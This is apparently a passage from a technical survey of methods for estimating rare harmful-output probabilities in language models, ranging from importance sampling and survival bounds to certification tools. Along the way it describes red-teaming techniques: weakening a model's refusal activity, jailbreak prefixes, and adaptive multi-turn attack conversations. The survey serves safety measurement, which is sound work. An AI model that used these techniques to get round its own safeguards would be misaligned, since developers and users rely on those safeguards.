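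These results are compatible with Angell's because the designs measure different things. The project took four responses to each reworded prompt. If rewording a prompt raised its failure probability 300-million-fold to 1.5 × 10^-3, four responses would include a failure only 0.6% of the time, so the increase would almost always go unnoticed. It would also be only 0.15 percentage points, too small to notice in an average harmfulness score.

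The project also looked for kinds of rewording that shift many models the same way, whereas Angell and colleagues picked the worst wording separately for each model and request. If rewording makes failure more likely for some prompts and less likely for others, the changes may cancel out in the average. In the sycophancy test, individual scores did change more after a rewording than after a repeat of the original prompt. But seven original prompts are too few to establish much about rewording in general.

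A failure probability therefore applies to one exact wording of a prompt. To make a claim about a request rather than one wording of it, a tester needs a rule for drawing wordings at random and should spread the responses over many of them. Angell and colleagues used the estimates from some of the rewrites to predict the highest failure probability among the others.

### Time to unsafe sampling

A tester can't send every possible prompt thousands of times. Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict from the text of a new prompt how long it will take to produce a failure, without generating any responses to it. Their time to unsafe sampling, T, is the number of the first response that the judge marks as a failure. If the responses to prompt x are independent and its failure probability is f(x), then

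P(T > t) = (1 − f(x))^t.

If f(x) is 1 in 1,000, the first failure comes at response 1,000 on average, but there is a 10% chance that it comes within the first 105 responses. A cautious prediction uses a low quantile like this one instead of the average.

To learn how T depends on the prompt, Davidov and colleagues draw 500 responses to each of a large set of training prompts. Many prompts produce no failure, so for those we know only that T is greater than 500. Statisticians call such observations censored. They also occur in medical trials, when some patients are still alive at the end, and survival analysis is the set of methods for using them. Davidov and colleagues use these data to train a model that predicts, for any prompt x and any level τ, the number q_τ(x) that T falls below with probability τ.

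These predictions may be wrong, so a second stage calibrates them on m new prompts. To find out whether a prompt fails before response q_τ(x), the tester may have to generate nearly that many responses, and a total budget of B responses doesn't stretch to every prompt. The tester therefore holds a lottery. Prompt i wins with probability π_i, and only winners get the full number of responses. If a prompt with a one-in-four chance of winning fails too early, it counts four times, to stand in for similar prompts that lost. The estimated share of prompts that fail earlier than predicted is

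α̂(τ) = (1/m) Σ_i S_i · 1[T_i < q_τ(X_i)] / π_i,

where S_i is 1 for winners and 0 for losers, and 1[...] is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The tester chooses the largest τ at which this estimate, there and at every lower level, is at most a tolerated share α, such as 10%. The lower bound for a new prompt is L(x) = q_τ(x) at that level.

Small values of π_i give a few prompts large weights, which makes the estimate noisy. Davidov and colleagues limit the weights by capping every prediction at a number M, so that no weight exceeds γ, the larger of mM/B and 1. They then choose the π_i that give the smallest average weight within the budget. If no π_i reaches 1, each is proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses the prompt needs. For example, a prompt that needs 400 responses has half the π_i of one that needs 100.

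The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used for training and calibration,

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / m]

for a new prompt X from the same distribution. This holds for any language model and any judge, and however inaccurate the predictions are. Inaccurate predictions can make the bound useless, however. L(x) = 1 is always valid, because the first failure can't come before the first response.

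Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 99,000, and using a classifier to flag toxic completions. With α = 10%, the bound held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget they tried. The theorem guarantees 85.6% at δ = 5%, given their γ of 2 and about 19,900 calibration prompts. Without calibration, the predictions were too cautious. A simpler random draw that ignored the prompts gave invalid bounds at small budgets.

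The cap M limits how rare a failure the method can address. When γ is 2, M is twice the average budget per calibration prompt. An average of 500 responses per prompt requires about 10 million responses in total, but no bound can exceed 1,000. With γ = 10, the cap rises to 5,000, but the guarantee falls to about 72%. Both caps are far too low to support a claim that a prompt can probably go a million responses without a failure.

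The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. If a tenth of all prompts fail almost immediately, the bounds for all the prompts in that tenth can be wrong while the method still meets its 90% target. Davidov and colleagues warn that someone who picks out the prompts with the highest bounds can't rely on the 90% guarantee for that group.

They also assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts. Users who reword a refused request until it works produce prompts from a different distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover those prompts.

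## Measuring very small failure probabilities on one prompt

Suppose a model fails on a prompt once in a million responses. Measuring that probability to within about 10% by counting failures takes around 100 million responses, because the count has to include about 100 failures. Rare-event estimation methods need far fewer responses. They direct the search towards failures, then correct for this when estimating the original model's failure probability.

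### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, the proposal, which fails more often than the model under test, the target. It weights each failure by the target's probability of producing that response divided by the proposal's.

Suppose the target fails on some prompt once in 10,000 responses, either by answering a harmful request directly or by wrapping the answer in a story. The proposal is a copy of the target that a tester has altered to refuse less.

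| Response | Target | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.99% | 50% | not needed |
| Direct answer | 0.002% | 40% | 0.00005 |
| Answer as a story | 0.008% | 10% | 0.0008 |

The tester draws 1,000 responses from the proposal and finds 390 direct answers and 104 stories. The estimate is

(390 × 0.00005 + 104 × 0.0008) / 1,000 = 0.000103,

which is close to the true value of 0.0001. Had the tester drawn 1,000 responses from the target instead, there would have been a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all.

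In a real test every response has its own weight, and the tester doesn't need to know the totals in the table. Let p be the target, q the proposal and J the judge's verdict. Multiplying and dividing by q leaves the failure probability of the prompt unchanged:

f(x) = Σ_y p(y | x) J(x, y) = Σ_y q(y | x) · [p(y | x) / q(y | x)] · J(x, y).

The last expression is an average over responses drawn from q, so k such responses give the estimate

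f̂ = (1/k) Σ_i w_i J(x, y_i), with w_i = p(y_i | x) / q(y_i | x).

If q can produce every failure that p can, this estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals f(x).

How much a single estimate varies depends on the proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

Var(f̂) = (f(x)² / k) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

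Here r is the share of the proposal's responses that are failures, and χ² measures how far its mix of failures differs from the target's. In the example, r is 0.5, and χ² is 2.25 because four fifths of the target's failures are stories while four fifths of the proposal's are direct answers. The bracket comes to 5.5, so the standard error with 1,000 responses is 7.4% of the true value. Counting would need about 1.8 million responses to reach the same standard error. A perfect proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target's failures. Every weight would then equal f(x), so one response would be enough, but building that proposal requires already knowing f(x).

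Long responses make the weights hard to control because each weight is a product of per-token probability ratios. If the target gives every token of a 200-token response a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is 1.05^200, or about 17,000.

### Building and choosing the proposal

Angell and colleagues make their proposal by weakening the internal activity that leads the target to refuse. They can choose how much to weaken it. Weakening it more produces more failures, but also text that the target would hardly ever write, which makes the weights more uneven.

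Two adjustments make the proposal closer to the target. The first samples each token from a mixture of the two models, with probabilities (1 − m)q + mp. Each token then multiplies the weight by at most 1/m, so the weight is always finite. It can still be huge, since with m = 0.2 the limit for 100 tokens is 5^100. The second adjustment samples only the first t tokens from the proposal and the rest from the target. The probabilities of the later tokens then cancel, so only the first t tokens affect the weight. This suits failures that depend mostly on how a response begins.

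The strength of the alteration, the mixing share m and the switching point t still need values. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method. They draw responses with randomly chosen settings, weight the failures as above, and select the combination φ that minimises

−(1/k) Σ_i w_i J(x, y_i) log q_φ(y_i | x).

They chose the settings under which the target's typical failures were most probable, and scored every combination on the same responses. They did this on a tenth of their 313 harmful requests, then used one proposal per target model for all 313.

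With 500 responses per request, this procedure could estimate probabilities near 10^-4. At that rate, counting failures among 500 responses would find none 95% of the time. Overall, Angell and colleagues matched the results of counting with a tenth to a twentieth as many responses. They also tested harmless but leading questions, 20 that invite flattery and 20 that invite invented facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer than invented facts.

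They checked their estimates against the 10,000 responses per request that they had drawn from each model. This check excludes every request that produced no failures in those responses, which is 73% of requests for Phi-4. It therefore covers probabilities of about 10^-4 and above, and even there it is rough, since one failure in 10,000 responses is compatible with a failure probability anywhere from 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. The estimate of 5 × 10^-12 for one request to Phi-4, which made a rewording look 300 million times worse, is seven orders of magnitude below anything in the check.

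### Unbiased estimates that are far too low

Suppose the tester in the example instead uses a proposal that gives direct answers half the time but a story only once in a million responses. A direct answer then has weight 0.00002/0.5 = 0.00004, and a story has weight 0.00008/0.000001 = 80.

In 999 of 1,000 tests with 1,000 responses each, no story appears. The tester sees about 500 direct answers and estimates a failure probability of 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. In the remaining test one story appears and the estimate jumps to about 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The average over all tests is

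0.00002 + 0.001 × 0.08 = 0.0001,

exactly the true value. The estimate is unbiased, and it is still five times too low nearly every time.

Testers cannot detect this problem from the data. They often check the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² over the observed failures, which drops when a few large weights dominate. In this example, all 500 observed failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is 500, the maximum possible. Yang and colleagues use effective sample size to guide the training of their proposals, but they stress that it cannot guarantee that a proposal covers failures nobody has observed.

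To measure how large such errors get, Yang and colleagues used events whose true probability they could find by other means, such as a particular token appearing anywhere in the output. At each step of an ordinary response, the model assigns that token some probability, even if it then draws another. Adding up these probabilities for as long as the token has not appeared, then averaging over responses, gives the probability of the event even if the token never appears in the sampled responses. This gave them reference values down to 10^-9.

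They then trained proposals by changing the target's weights to make the event more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the proposal settled on a few ways of producing the event and the estimates came out far too low, and when it was too strong, the event stayed rare. A penalty that adjusted itself during training worked well on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019. For events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, 128 responses were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of 15 of the truth. For events between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed over 800 times less computation than counting, even including training, which took 38,400 responses per event.

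A single token is a simpler event than a harmful answer, and gains were smaller for more complicated events. For events in which three given words all appear, in any order, the largest gain was a factor of 11. Counting was more efficient for four of the five such events, though those four were also fairly common, with probabilities of 8 × 10^-5 or more. The method also needs a training signal that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to failing. A token's log-probability provides this signal, but someone has to design one for a harmful answer.

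Yang and colleagues also found that a common accuracy score can favor estimates that are too low. Under mean squared relative error, an underestimate has an error of at most 1, even if the estimate is zero, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. For one token with a probability near 10^-10, the estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by this score that token showed the largest improvement over counting. Underestimates are the greater concern in safety testing, so Yang and colleagues report how many orders of magnitude an estimate is from the true probability.

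Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, deliberately made an estimate miss some failures. They had a 33-million-parameter model write stories and counted a story as toxic if a classifier scored it 5 or higher. Angell's method, with a proposal made for this definition, came within 3% of the reference value of 4.4 × 10^-5. They then lowered the cut-off to 3, which included milder stories, and reused the same responses. The true probability rose to 2.9 × 10^-4, but the estimate reached only 1.2 × 10^-4 because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories. A tester who changes the judge's rule therefore needs a new proposal as well as new labels.

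Their own method, Weighted Ensemble, was 1% to 14% off after the same change. It draws every token from the target, so it has no separate proposal that could undersample some failures. It writes many responses in parallel, pauses at intervals, and groups the unfinished ones by how close they seem to failing. Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished responses look like refusals and two look like the start of an answer. The method might continue 50 copies from each group, weighting each copy from the small group by 0.02/50 and each copy from the large group by 0.98/50. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but bad groups make it noisy. In one story test, the best version needed about half as many responses as counting did to reach the same precision.

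Liu and colleagues also tested Angell's method on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, with 1,024 responses for each estimate. The estimates were 31% and 44% too low in two categories of request and 129% too high in a third. Across the three categories, their proposal failed on 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of its responses, while the target failed on 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. A proposal that fails about as often as the target doesn't reduce the number of responses needed. These errors therefore mainly reflect a weak proposal, and failures that occur 2% to 4% of the time aren't rare.

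### Adding up branches of the output tree

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token.

The method works only for failures that later text cannot undo. The search repeatedly picks the most promising unfinished response, takes the model's K most probable next tokens, and has the judge check each extension. When an extension is a failure, the search adds its probability to a running total and stops extending it. After using half the budget, the search stops branching and completes promising responses with the most probable tokens.

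The total cannot exceed the true failure probability. Let s₁, …, s_m be the failed partial responses. None of them is the beginning of another, so a complete response can begin with at most one of them, and any response that does is a failure:

P(s₁) + … + P(s_m) = P(response begins with one of s₁, …, s_m) ≤ f(x).

If a search finds three openings that reveal a password, with probabilities of 3 × 10^-7, 2 × 10^-7 and 10^-8, then the model reveals it with probability at least 5.1 × 10^-7. This lower bound holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence, however the search chose its branches. Nazeri and colleagues guide their search by comparing the model's internal activity with the activity that harmful responses produce. If this comparison is misleading, the bound gets smaller but stays valid.

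In the two main experiments, on Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, counting gave a lower bound of zero with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the same budget, the tree search gave lower bounds from about 10^-34 to 10^-6, except for two zeros at temperature 0.2. The comparison was uneven, because the upper bounds from counting imply that 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 11 to 95 complete responses. The search also finds failures that a developer can use in further training. In one case it found an odd opening, "IAA", which was always among the ten most probable tokens and led to harmful answers.

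A lower bound above zero refutes the claim that a prompt has zero risk. This is informative only if the model samples with a cut-off, as in these experiments, where it sampled from only the top K tokens. Without a cut-off, the claim is false anyway. To refute a claim with a threshold, such as "below one in a million", the bound has to exceed the threshold. Only one of the prompts that Nazeri and colleagues tried, a question about bank robbery, gave a bound above one in a million (1.3 × 10^-6).

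A small lower bound on the failure probability does not show that a prompt is safe. A bound of 10^-34 is compatible with a true probability of 10^-34 or of 50%. On another request about robbing banks, Llama 3.1 8B failed in 8.6% of ordinary responses at temperature 1, which gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 2.4%. The tree's lower bound on the same request was 4 × 10^-9. When failures are spread over many different responses, a search that adds up their probabilities one response at a time finds only a tiny part of the total.

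The certainty also applies only to what the judge marks as a failure. In several experiments the judge was a list of forbidden words. This guarantees that failures are irreversible, but it also counts a refusal as a failure if it mentions one of the words. A search for outputs the judge will flag is likely to find the judge's false alarms too.

### Lower bounds are easier than upper bounds

Importance sampling also gives a lower bound, though only a statistical one. The estimate is never negative and its average is f(x), so by Markov's inequality it can exceed 20 times f(x) in at most 5% of repetitions. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower confidence bound, even if the proposal is poor. If a fresh set of responses gives an estimate of 10^-4, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at least 5 in a million. The same reasoning applies to Weighted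 Ensemble.

A safety claim requires an upper bound, and there is no similar way to get one. If the proposal almost never produces some kind of failure, only responses from the target can reveal it. So unless the tester assumes that the proposal covers every way of failing, a claim of "below one in a million" still requires 3 million responses from the target without a failure, by the rule of three.

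The output tree could in principle give an upper bound on the failure probability, because any complete response that the judge accepts is not a failure. If the accepted responses in the tree have a total probability of 90%, the prompt fails at most 10% of the time. Lowering that bound to one in a million would require listing accepted responses with a total probability of 99.9999%. That may be feasible for a prompt that always gets the same short refusal, but not for one with many possible answers.

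### Markov chain sampling

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a technique from chemistry, where it serves to study rare reactions. They start with an ordinary response, cut it at a random token and let the model write the rest again. A score φ measures the property of interest. For responses of fixed length, the new version replaces the old one with probability

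min(1, exp(b[φ(new) − φ(old)])).

With b = 1, a version with a higher score always replaces the old one, and a version that scores two points lower replaces it 14% of the time. Repeating these steps produces a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. In the long run, the chain visits each response y in proportion to p(y | x) exp(bφ(y)), so high-scoring responses become much more frequent. The model generates every new ending, so its probabilities cancel out of the replacement rule, and the tester needs only the text.

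To recover probabilities under the original model, the tester weights each response in proportion to exp(−bφ(y)). The scale of these weights depends on an unknown constant, the average of exp(bφ(y)) over the model's ordinary responses. Dorman and colleagues run chains at ten values of b in each direction, add 200,000 ordinary responses, and solve for all the constants together.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* examines how often TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, produces text that is very hard to read. It measures this with a standard readability index based on the length of words and sentences. According to the conference's summary of the paper, 8 million generations were enough to study responses that should occur about once in a hundred trillion. Many of the least readable responses were repetitive nonsense. One story has a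 character called Trurururu and soon becomes mostly the syllable "ru".

The estimates become exact only as the chains grow infinitely long. Dorman and colleagues discard the first tenth of each run and any value of b at which parallel chains disagree, and they resample whole chains to get 96% confidence intervals. Even so, doubling the chain length changed some of the smallest estimates by nearly their full size. They expect only the order of magnitude of those estimates to be right.

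Readability changes gradually as a text changes, which gives the chain a direction to follow. Harmful compliance often doesn't change gradually, and if nearly every response scores zero, the chain moves at random. Dorman and colleagues say that such failures need a smoother substitute score. Yang and colleagues ran the method on their token events and gave it 38% more computation than their own method. It estimated moderately rare events well but never produced events with probabilities below about 10^-5. They suspect that a chain that edits one response at a time rarely reaches isolated ways of failing, so it can miss them just as a poor proposal does.

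### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, avoid weights altogether. (A rollout is one sampled response.) They take Qwen 3 4B and a version of it without the internal feature that leads to refusals, and blend the two models' token scores:

z(c) = c · z_original + (1 − c) · z_altered.

At c = 0 the blend is the altered model, which complies readily, and at c = 1 it is the original. The method is to measure the compliance rate at values of c where compliance is still common, fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extend the line to c = 1. If 10% of responses comply at c = 0.6 and 1% at c = 0.7, the rate falls tenfold with every 0.1 increase in c, and the predicted rate for the original model is 10^-5.

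Extrapolation magnifies small errors. If the true rate at c = 0.7 is 1% but two of 100 responses happen to comply, a line through the same two points predicts 1.6 × 10^-4, which is 16 times what the true rate would give. Fitting more points reduces this error, but doesn't help if the relation isn't a straight line near c = 1. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in their data and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

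The figure of 30 comes from a ranking task. They started with prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and kept those with which the model had never complied in 100 responses. They then split these by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 responses, and measured how well each method's estimates ranked the prompts with some compliance above those with none. Extrapolation ranked them as well as counting did with 30 times as many responses. A method can rank prompts well even if all its probabilities are wrong by a factor of ten, so the result supports using extrapolation to decide which prompts deserve a larger test. Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling, but the version they tested drew responses directly from the altered model, without the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to limit the weights.

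Extrapolation works for any pass/fail test. For example, the test could be whether an automated attacker gets a harmful answer at some point in a long conversation. The other methods would need considerable adaptation to handle this case.

### Access, guarantees and model size

| Method | Access required | Guarantee | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, Angell and colleagues | Weights | Unbiased estimate | 1 to 14 billion parameters |
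| Importance sampling with a trained proposal, Yang and colleagues | Weights, and the means to train them | Unbiased estimate | 120 million and 2.6 billion |
| Weighted Ensemble, Liu and colleagues | Internal activity | Unbiased estimate | 33 million to 8 billion |
| Output tree, Nazeri and colleagues | Next-token probabilities, and internal activity to guide the search | Proved lower bound | 3 to 14 billion |
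| Markov chain, Dorman and colleagues | Responses only | Correct in the limit of long chains | 8 million |
| Extrapolation, Pernice and Aranguri | Token scores of the model and of a less safe version | None | 4 billion |

The developer of a commercial model could use any of these methods. Outside testers usually see only text, so they can use only the Markov chain, and only if the provider lets them write the beginning of a response for the model to continue. This method also has the least evidence that it works for harmful behaviour, because Dorman and colleagues tested it on readability and log-probability in a model about a thousand times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

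## Testing a defined population of prompts

Nobody can list all the prompts that users might send, but testers can define a prompt distribution by writing down a rule for drawing prompts. Anyone who has the rule can then sample prompts and estimate the population failure rate F. The size of the population doesn't matter, since 3,000 draws without a failure support the same upper bound on F whether the rule can produce a thousand different prompts or 10^100.

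The rule might be a sentence with blanks and a list of words for each blank, a random walk through a network of related questions, or a formula that turns random numbers into text. It must specify the possible choices and their probabilities, because F is an average weighted by those probabilities.

### A specification written as a program

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for such rules. A Lumos program, called a specification, starts from a graph, which is a set of items with links between related ones. The program draws some items at random, inserts them into a template to make a prompt, sends the prompt to the model and has a judge mark the response. After a set number of trials, Lumos passes the marks to a statistical procedure such as the Clopper–Pearson interval.

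One program tests whether a model that accepts images can tell when a car should brake in the rain:

1. Draw what lies ahead of the car, either a barrier or nothing.
2. Add heavy rain and send the scene to a driving simulator, which renders a picture of it.
3. Show the model the picture and ask whether the vehicle needs to stop.
4. Record a success if the model answers "yes" with a barrier ahead or "no" without one.
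5. Run 200 trials and compute a 95% interval for the success rate.

With greedy decoding, Qwen2-VL 7B had a certified success rate of 79% to 90%, so its failure rate was between 10% and 21%. For Llava 1.5 7B, the failure rate was between 29% and 42%.

These intervals hold only for the mix of scenes in the first step. Suppose a model is right in 95% of scenes with a barrier and 70% of scenes without one. Its success rate is 82.5% if half the scenes have a barrier, but 70.3% if only 1% do. The mix also determines how well a model can do without using the picture. In clear weather, Llava succeeded 19% to 30% of the time. If half of those scenes had a barrier, it would have scored higher by giving the same answer every time.

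The starkest result comes from a different program, in which the model must judge whether a right turn is possible. Qwen2-VL's success rate fell from 78–88% in clear weather to 3–10% in heavy rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call the incorrect responses unsafe, but the road is always clear in this test, so every failure is a refusal to turn. In the example they print, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor. The judge's rule counts this as a mistake, but it is much less dangerous than Llava's mistake in another scene, where Llava overlooked a barrier and described the road as clear.

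A Clopper–Pearson interval requires independent trials that all follow the same distribution. Lumos starts every trial from the same state with fresh random numbers. The tester has to make sure that the judge and other outside tools don't remember earlier trials or change during the test. For example, a model judge remembers earlier trials if it reads all the responses in one long chat, and it changes if its provider updates it halfway through.

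An ordinary Python script could run the same tests, but Chaudhary and colleagues argue that scripts obscure the definition of the population with technical detail, so safety researchers and policymakers can't check it. When they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the specifications in both Python and Lumos, the Lumos versions were about half as long.

Lumos can also sample prompts at random and calculate a guaranteed bound for each one. In a privacy test, it placed random adversarial instructions before requests to complete an email address from the Enron archive. A tool called Beaver bounded the probability of a safe response to each prompt, taking all possible responses into account. Averaged over ten specifications with 50 prompts each, the certified probability of a safe response was 52% to 76% for Qwen 3 4B and 39% to 90% for Llama 3.2 3B. Counting one ordinary response per prompt gave 94%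 to 99% for both models. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to decoding, because ordinary responses follow the model's default settings while Beaver covers everything the model could generate. The higher figures therefore apply only to the default settings.

### Certificates for bias, knowledge and conversations

The first certificates of this kind came from separate projects, each with its own rule for drawing prompts. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures bias using sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as men or women. Each trial draws a random prefix, puts it before every prompt in the set, and has a detector compare the responses. The prefixes are random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get past safety training), or jailbreaks with small random changes to their embeddings (the lists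 of numbers that represent tokens inside a model).

A certificate covers one set of questions, because only the prefix varies. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a local specification and add that it concerns the average prefix, not the worst one. They found that mixtures and altered embeddings easily produced biased responses, and that larger models were not consistently less biased.

*Quantitative Certification of Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) did find that certified performance improved with the number of parameters. A later medical version, which Lumos can also express, draws a drug, a disease the drug treats and a disease for which it is dangerous from a database of about four million medical relations. The model has to pick the drug that fits both descriptions. The drawn items determine the right answer, so the judge only has to check which option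 the model chose. This avoids most of the judging errors that affect questions about harm.

Conversations are harder to cover because the possibilities multiply with every turn. If a benchmark has 20 attack conversations of five questions each, recombining the 100 questions gives 100^5, or ten billion, conversations. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* that every model fails somewhere in so large a space. Finding that a model can fail therefore doesn't distinguish it from other models, so they measure the failure rate instead.

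They link harmful and related questions with similar meanings into a graph and draw conversations from it in several ways. The simplest method picks unrelated questions. Another follows a path of linked questions, which can be forced to end at a harmful one. An adaptive version tends to move closer to the harmful goal after the model answers and further away after it refuses. A conversation counts as a failure if any response in it reveals the dangerous information. For the worst model, the lower bound on the failure rate reached 70% at 95% confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier had the lowest rates, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest.

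Wang and colleagues interpret an interval of 40% to 60% as proof that at least 40% of the possible conversations can cause a failure. This follows only if the sampling rule draws all conversations equally often. If the rule favours some questions, a small share of the conversations could produce a 40% failure rate. In the adaptive version, the questions also depend on the model's answers, so the same attacker produces different conversations with different models.

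Treating a whole conversation as one trial avoids having to combine guarantees for single turns, which weaken as the conversation gets longer. If each turn in a 50-turn conversation is safe with probability at least 99%, multiplying these probabilities gives a lower bound of only 60.5% for the whole conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reduces this loss by grouping similar stretches of conversation and bounding the safety of the stretches and of the moves between them separately. If only two of the 50 turns have a 1% risk and the others are safe with probability 99.9%, the product is 93%.

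### Choosing settings that keep risk under a target

A developer may want to know which settings of a system keep its failure rate below a limit. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) tests many settings and divides the permitted error among them, as in Bonferroni's correction. Suppose there are five settings, a total error of 5% is split evenly among them, and each response either passes or fails. For a limit of 10%, a setting then qualifies if it fails on at most 34 of 500 prompts. At 95% confidence, all the qualifying settings have failure rates below 10%, so the developer can choose any of them.

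Their own system writes a response in short passages. A guard model scores each passage, and the system rewrites any that score badly. The main setting controls how strict the system is about rewriting. On two sets of harmful requests with added attack strings, every certified setting kept the measured risk under the 10% limit.

Risk here means the probability of harm that a guard model assigns to the response. If the same guard also triggers the rewriting, a harmful passage that it misses is neither rewritten nor counted as risky. The proof concerns the average risk over prompts, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on the risk of each prompt.

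### Populations in which few prompts fail

A few hundred sampled prompts are enough to estimate a failure rate near 10%. If only one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, testers need rare-event estimation methods that search over prompts instead of responses. Wu and Hilton studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center.

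Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token. They kept the problem simple. The models had one, two or four layers and produced a single token by greedy decoding, so only the prompt was random. Prompts had a fixed length, and the token at each position was drawn independently. Eight distributions of such prompts imitated English text, computer code and other material. Wu and Hilton chose output tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which they knew from far larger random samples, and gave each method compute equivalent to about 65,000 runs of the model.

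Two of the methods use importance sampling. They calculate how strongly each input token pushes the model towards the target output, draw prompts that contain more of the effective tokens, and reweight the results. One chooses the token at each position independently. The other runs a Markov chain that replaces one token at a time, so it can find tokens that work only in combination. The Markov chain method did better on the larger models but worse on the smaller ones.

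The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity and don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. The better one records the activity just before the model chooses its output and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial records from n prompts, or over four billion from 65,000. The estimate is the share of these records that would produce the target token. The calculation assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

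Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation, but ARC is more interested in extrapolation because importance sampling doesn't work when nobody can find a prompt that makes the model fail. For example, if a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits, finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives an estimated probability of 2^-256. ARC also concedes that single-token outputs are not a realistic danger, since a developer could block a harmful token with a filter.

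### Measuring five nines

Engineers call a success rate of 99.999% "five nines". It corresponds to a failure rate p of 10^-5. The standard error of a rate estimated from n independent runs is about √(p/n), so reducing it to ε takes

n ≈ p/ε² = 10^-5 / (10^-6)² = 10^7 runs

if ε is 10^-6. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduce this cost by exploiting the fact that failures cluster.

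The populations come from nine school arithmetic problems with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gives about 100,000 versions of each problem. The model answers a version K times, and a wrong majority vote or a tie counts as a failure. Voting filters out occasional errors. If a model gets a problem wrong 10% of the time, a vote of 16 answers fails at most about 6 times in 100,000.

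The remaining failures are systematic. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of GPT-OSS 20B's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math 7B's failures involved one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted into teaspoons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

Kim and colleagues find such values with the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues used to tune their proposals. The method first draws all values equally often, then over ten rounds shifts probability towards those that appear in failures. Importance weights correct the final estimate for this shift. The original distribution makes up at least 10% of the final sampling distribution, so no weight can exceed 10.

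In most tests, uniform sampling needed between 1 and 17 times as many runs as this method to reach the same precision. The largest ratio was 156, for Gemini on the template with the 35 × 43 error. On another template, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were spread out, the method barely reduced the number of runs. Each run is a whole vote of K answers, so ten million runs with K = 16 would require 160 million answers.

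Few of the measured failure rates come near the five-nines standard of at most 0.001%. On one template, the rate was 0.025% for GPT-OSS, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. An ordinary benchmark of a few hundred questions would miss these differences. Where a million draws produced no failures, the upper end of the 99% interval is 5.3 × 10^-6, which would meet the standard for that template. However, these draws reused 16 to 40 stored answers per problem, and the interval doesn't account for random variation in the stored answers.

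### A small probability as a product of larger ones

Templates limit a test to questions that someone has thought of. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses RareTrap, a method that generates prompts from random numbers. RareTrap draws 200 numbers from a normal distribution. For each of the prompt's 40 positions, it rotates this list in a fixed way, converts it into a point among the token embeddings of a helper model, such as Qwen3 0.6B, and fills the position with the token nearest to that point. The same numbers always give the same prompt, and similar numbers tend to give similar prompts.

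The tests cover two behaviours that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that are almost entirely repetition. RareTrap needs only the text of the responses, so it also works on commercial models.

It estimates rare failures with subset simulation, a technique from structural engineering. Let F_m be the failure of interest and F_1, F_2, … a series of milder events, each of which contains the next. Then

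P(F_m) = P(F_1) × P(F_2 | F_1) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the milder events were responses above certain lengths, which the method sets so that a tenth of the prompts reach the next one:

| Prompts tested | Next length | Share that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random prompts | 878 tokens | 0.1 |
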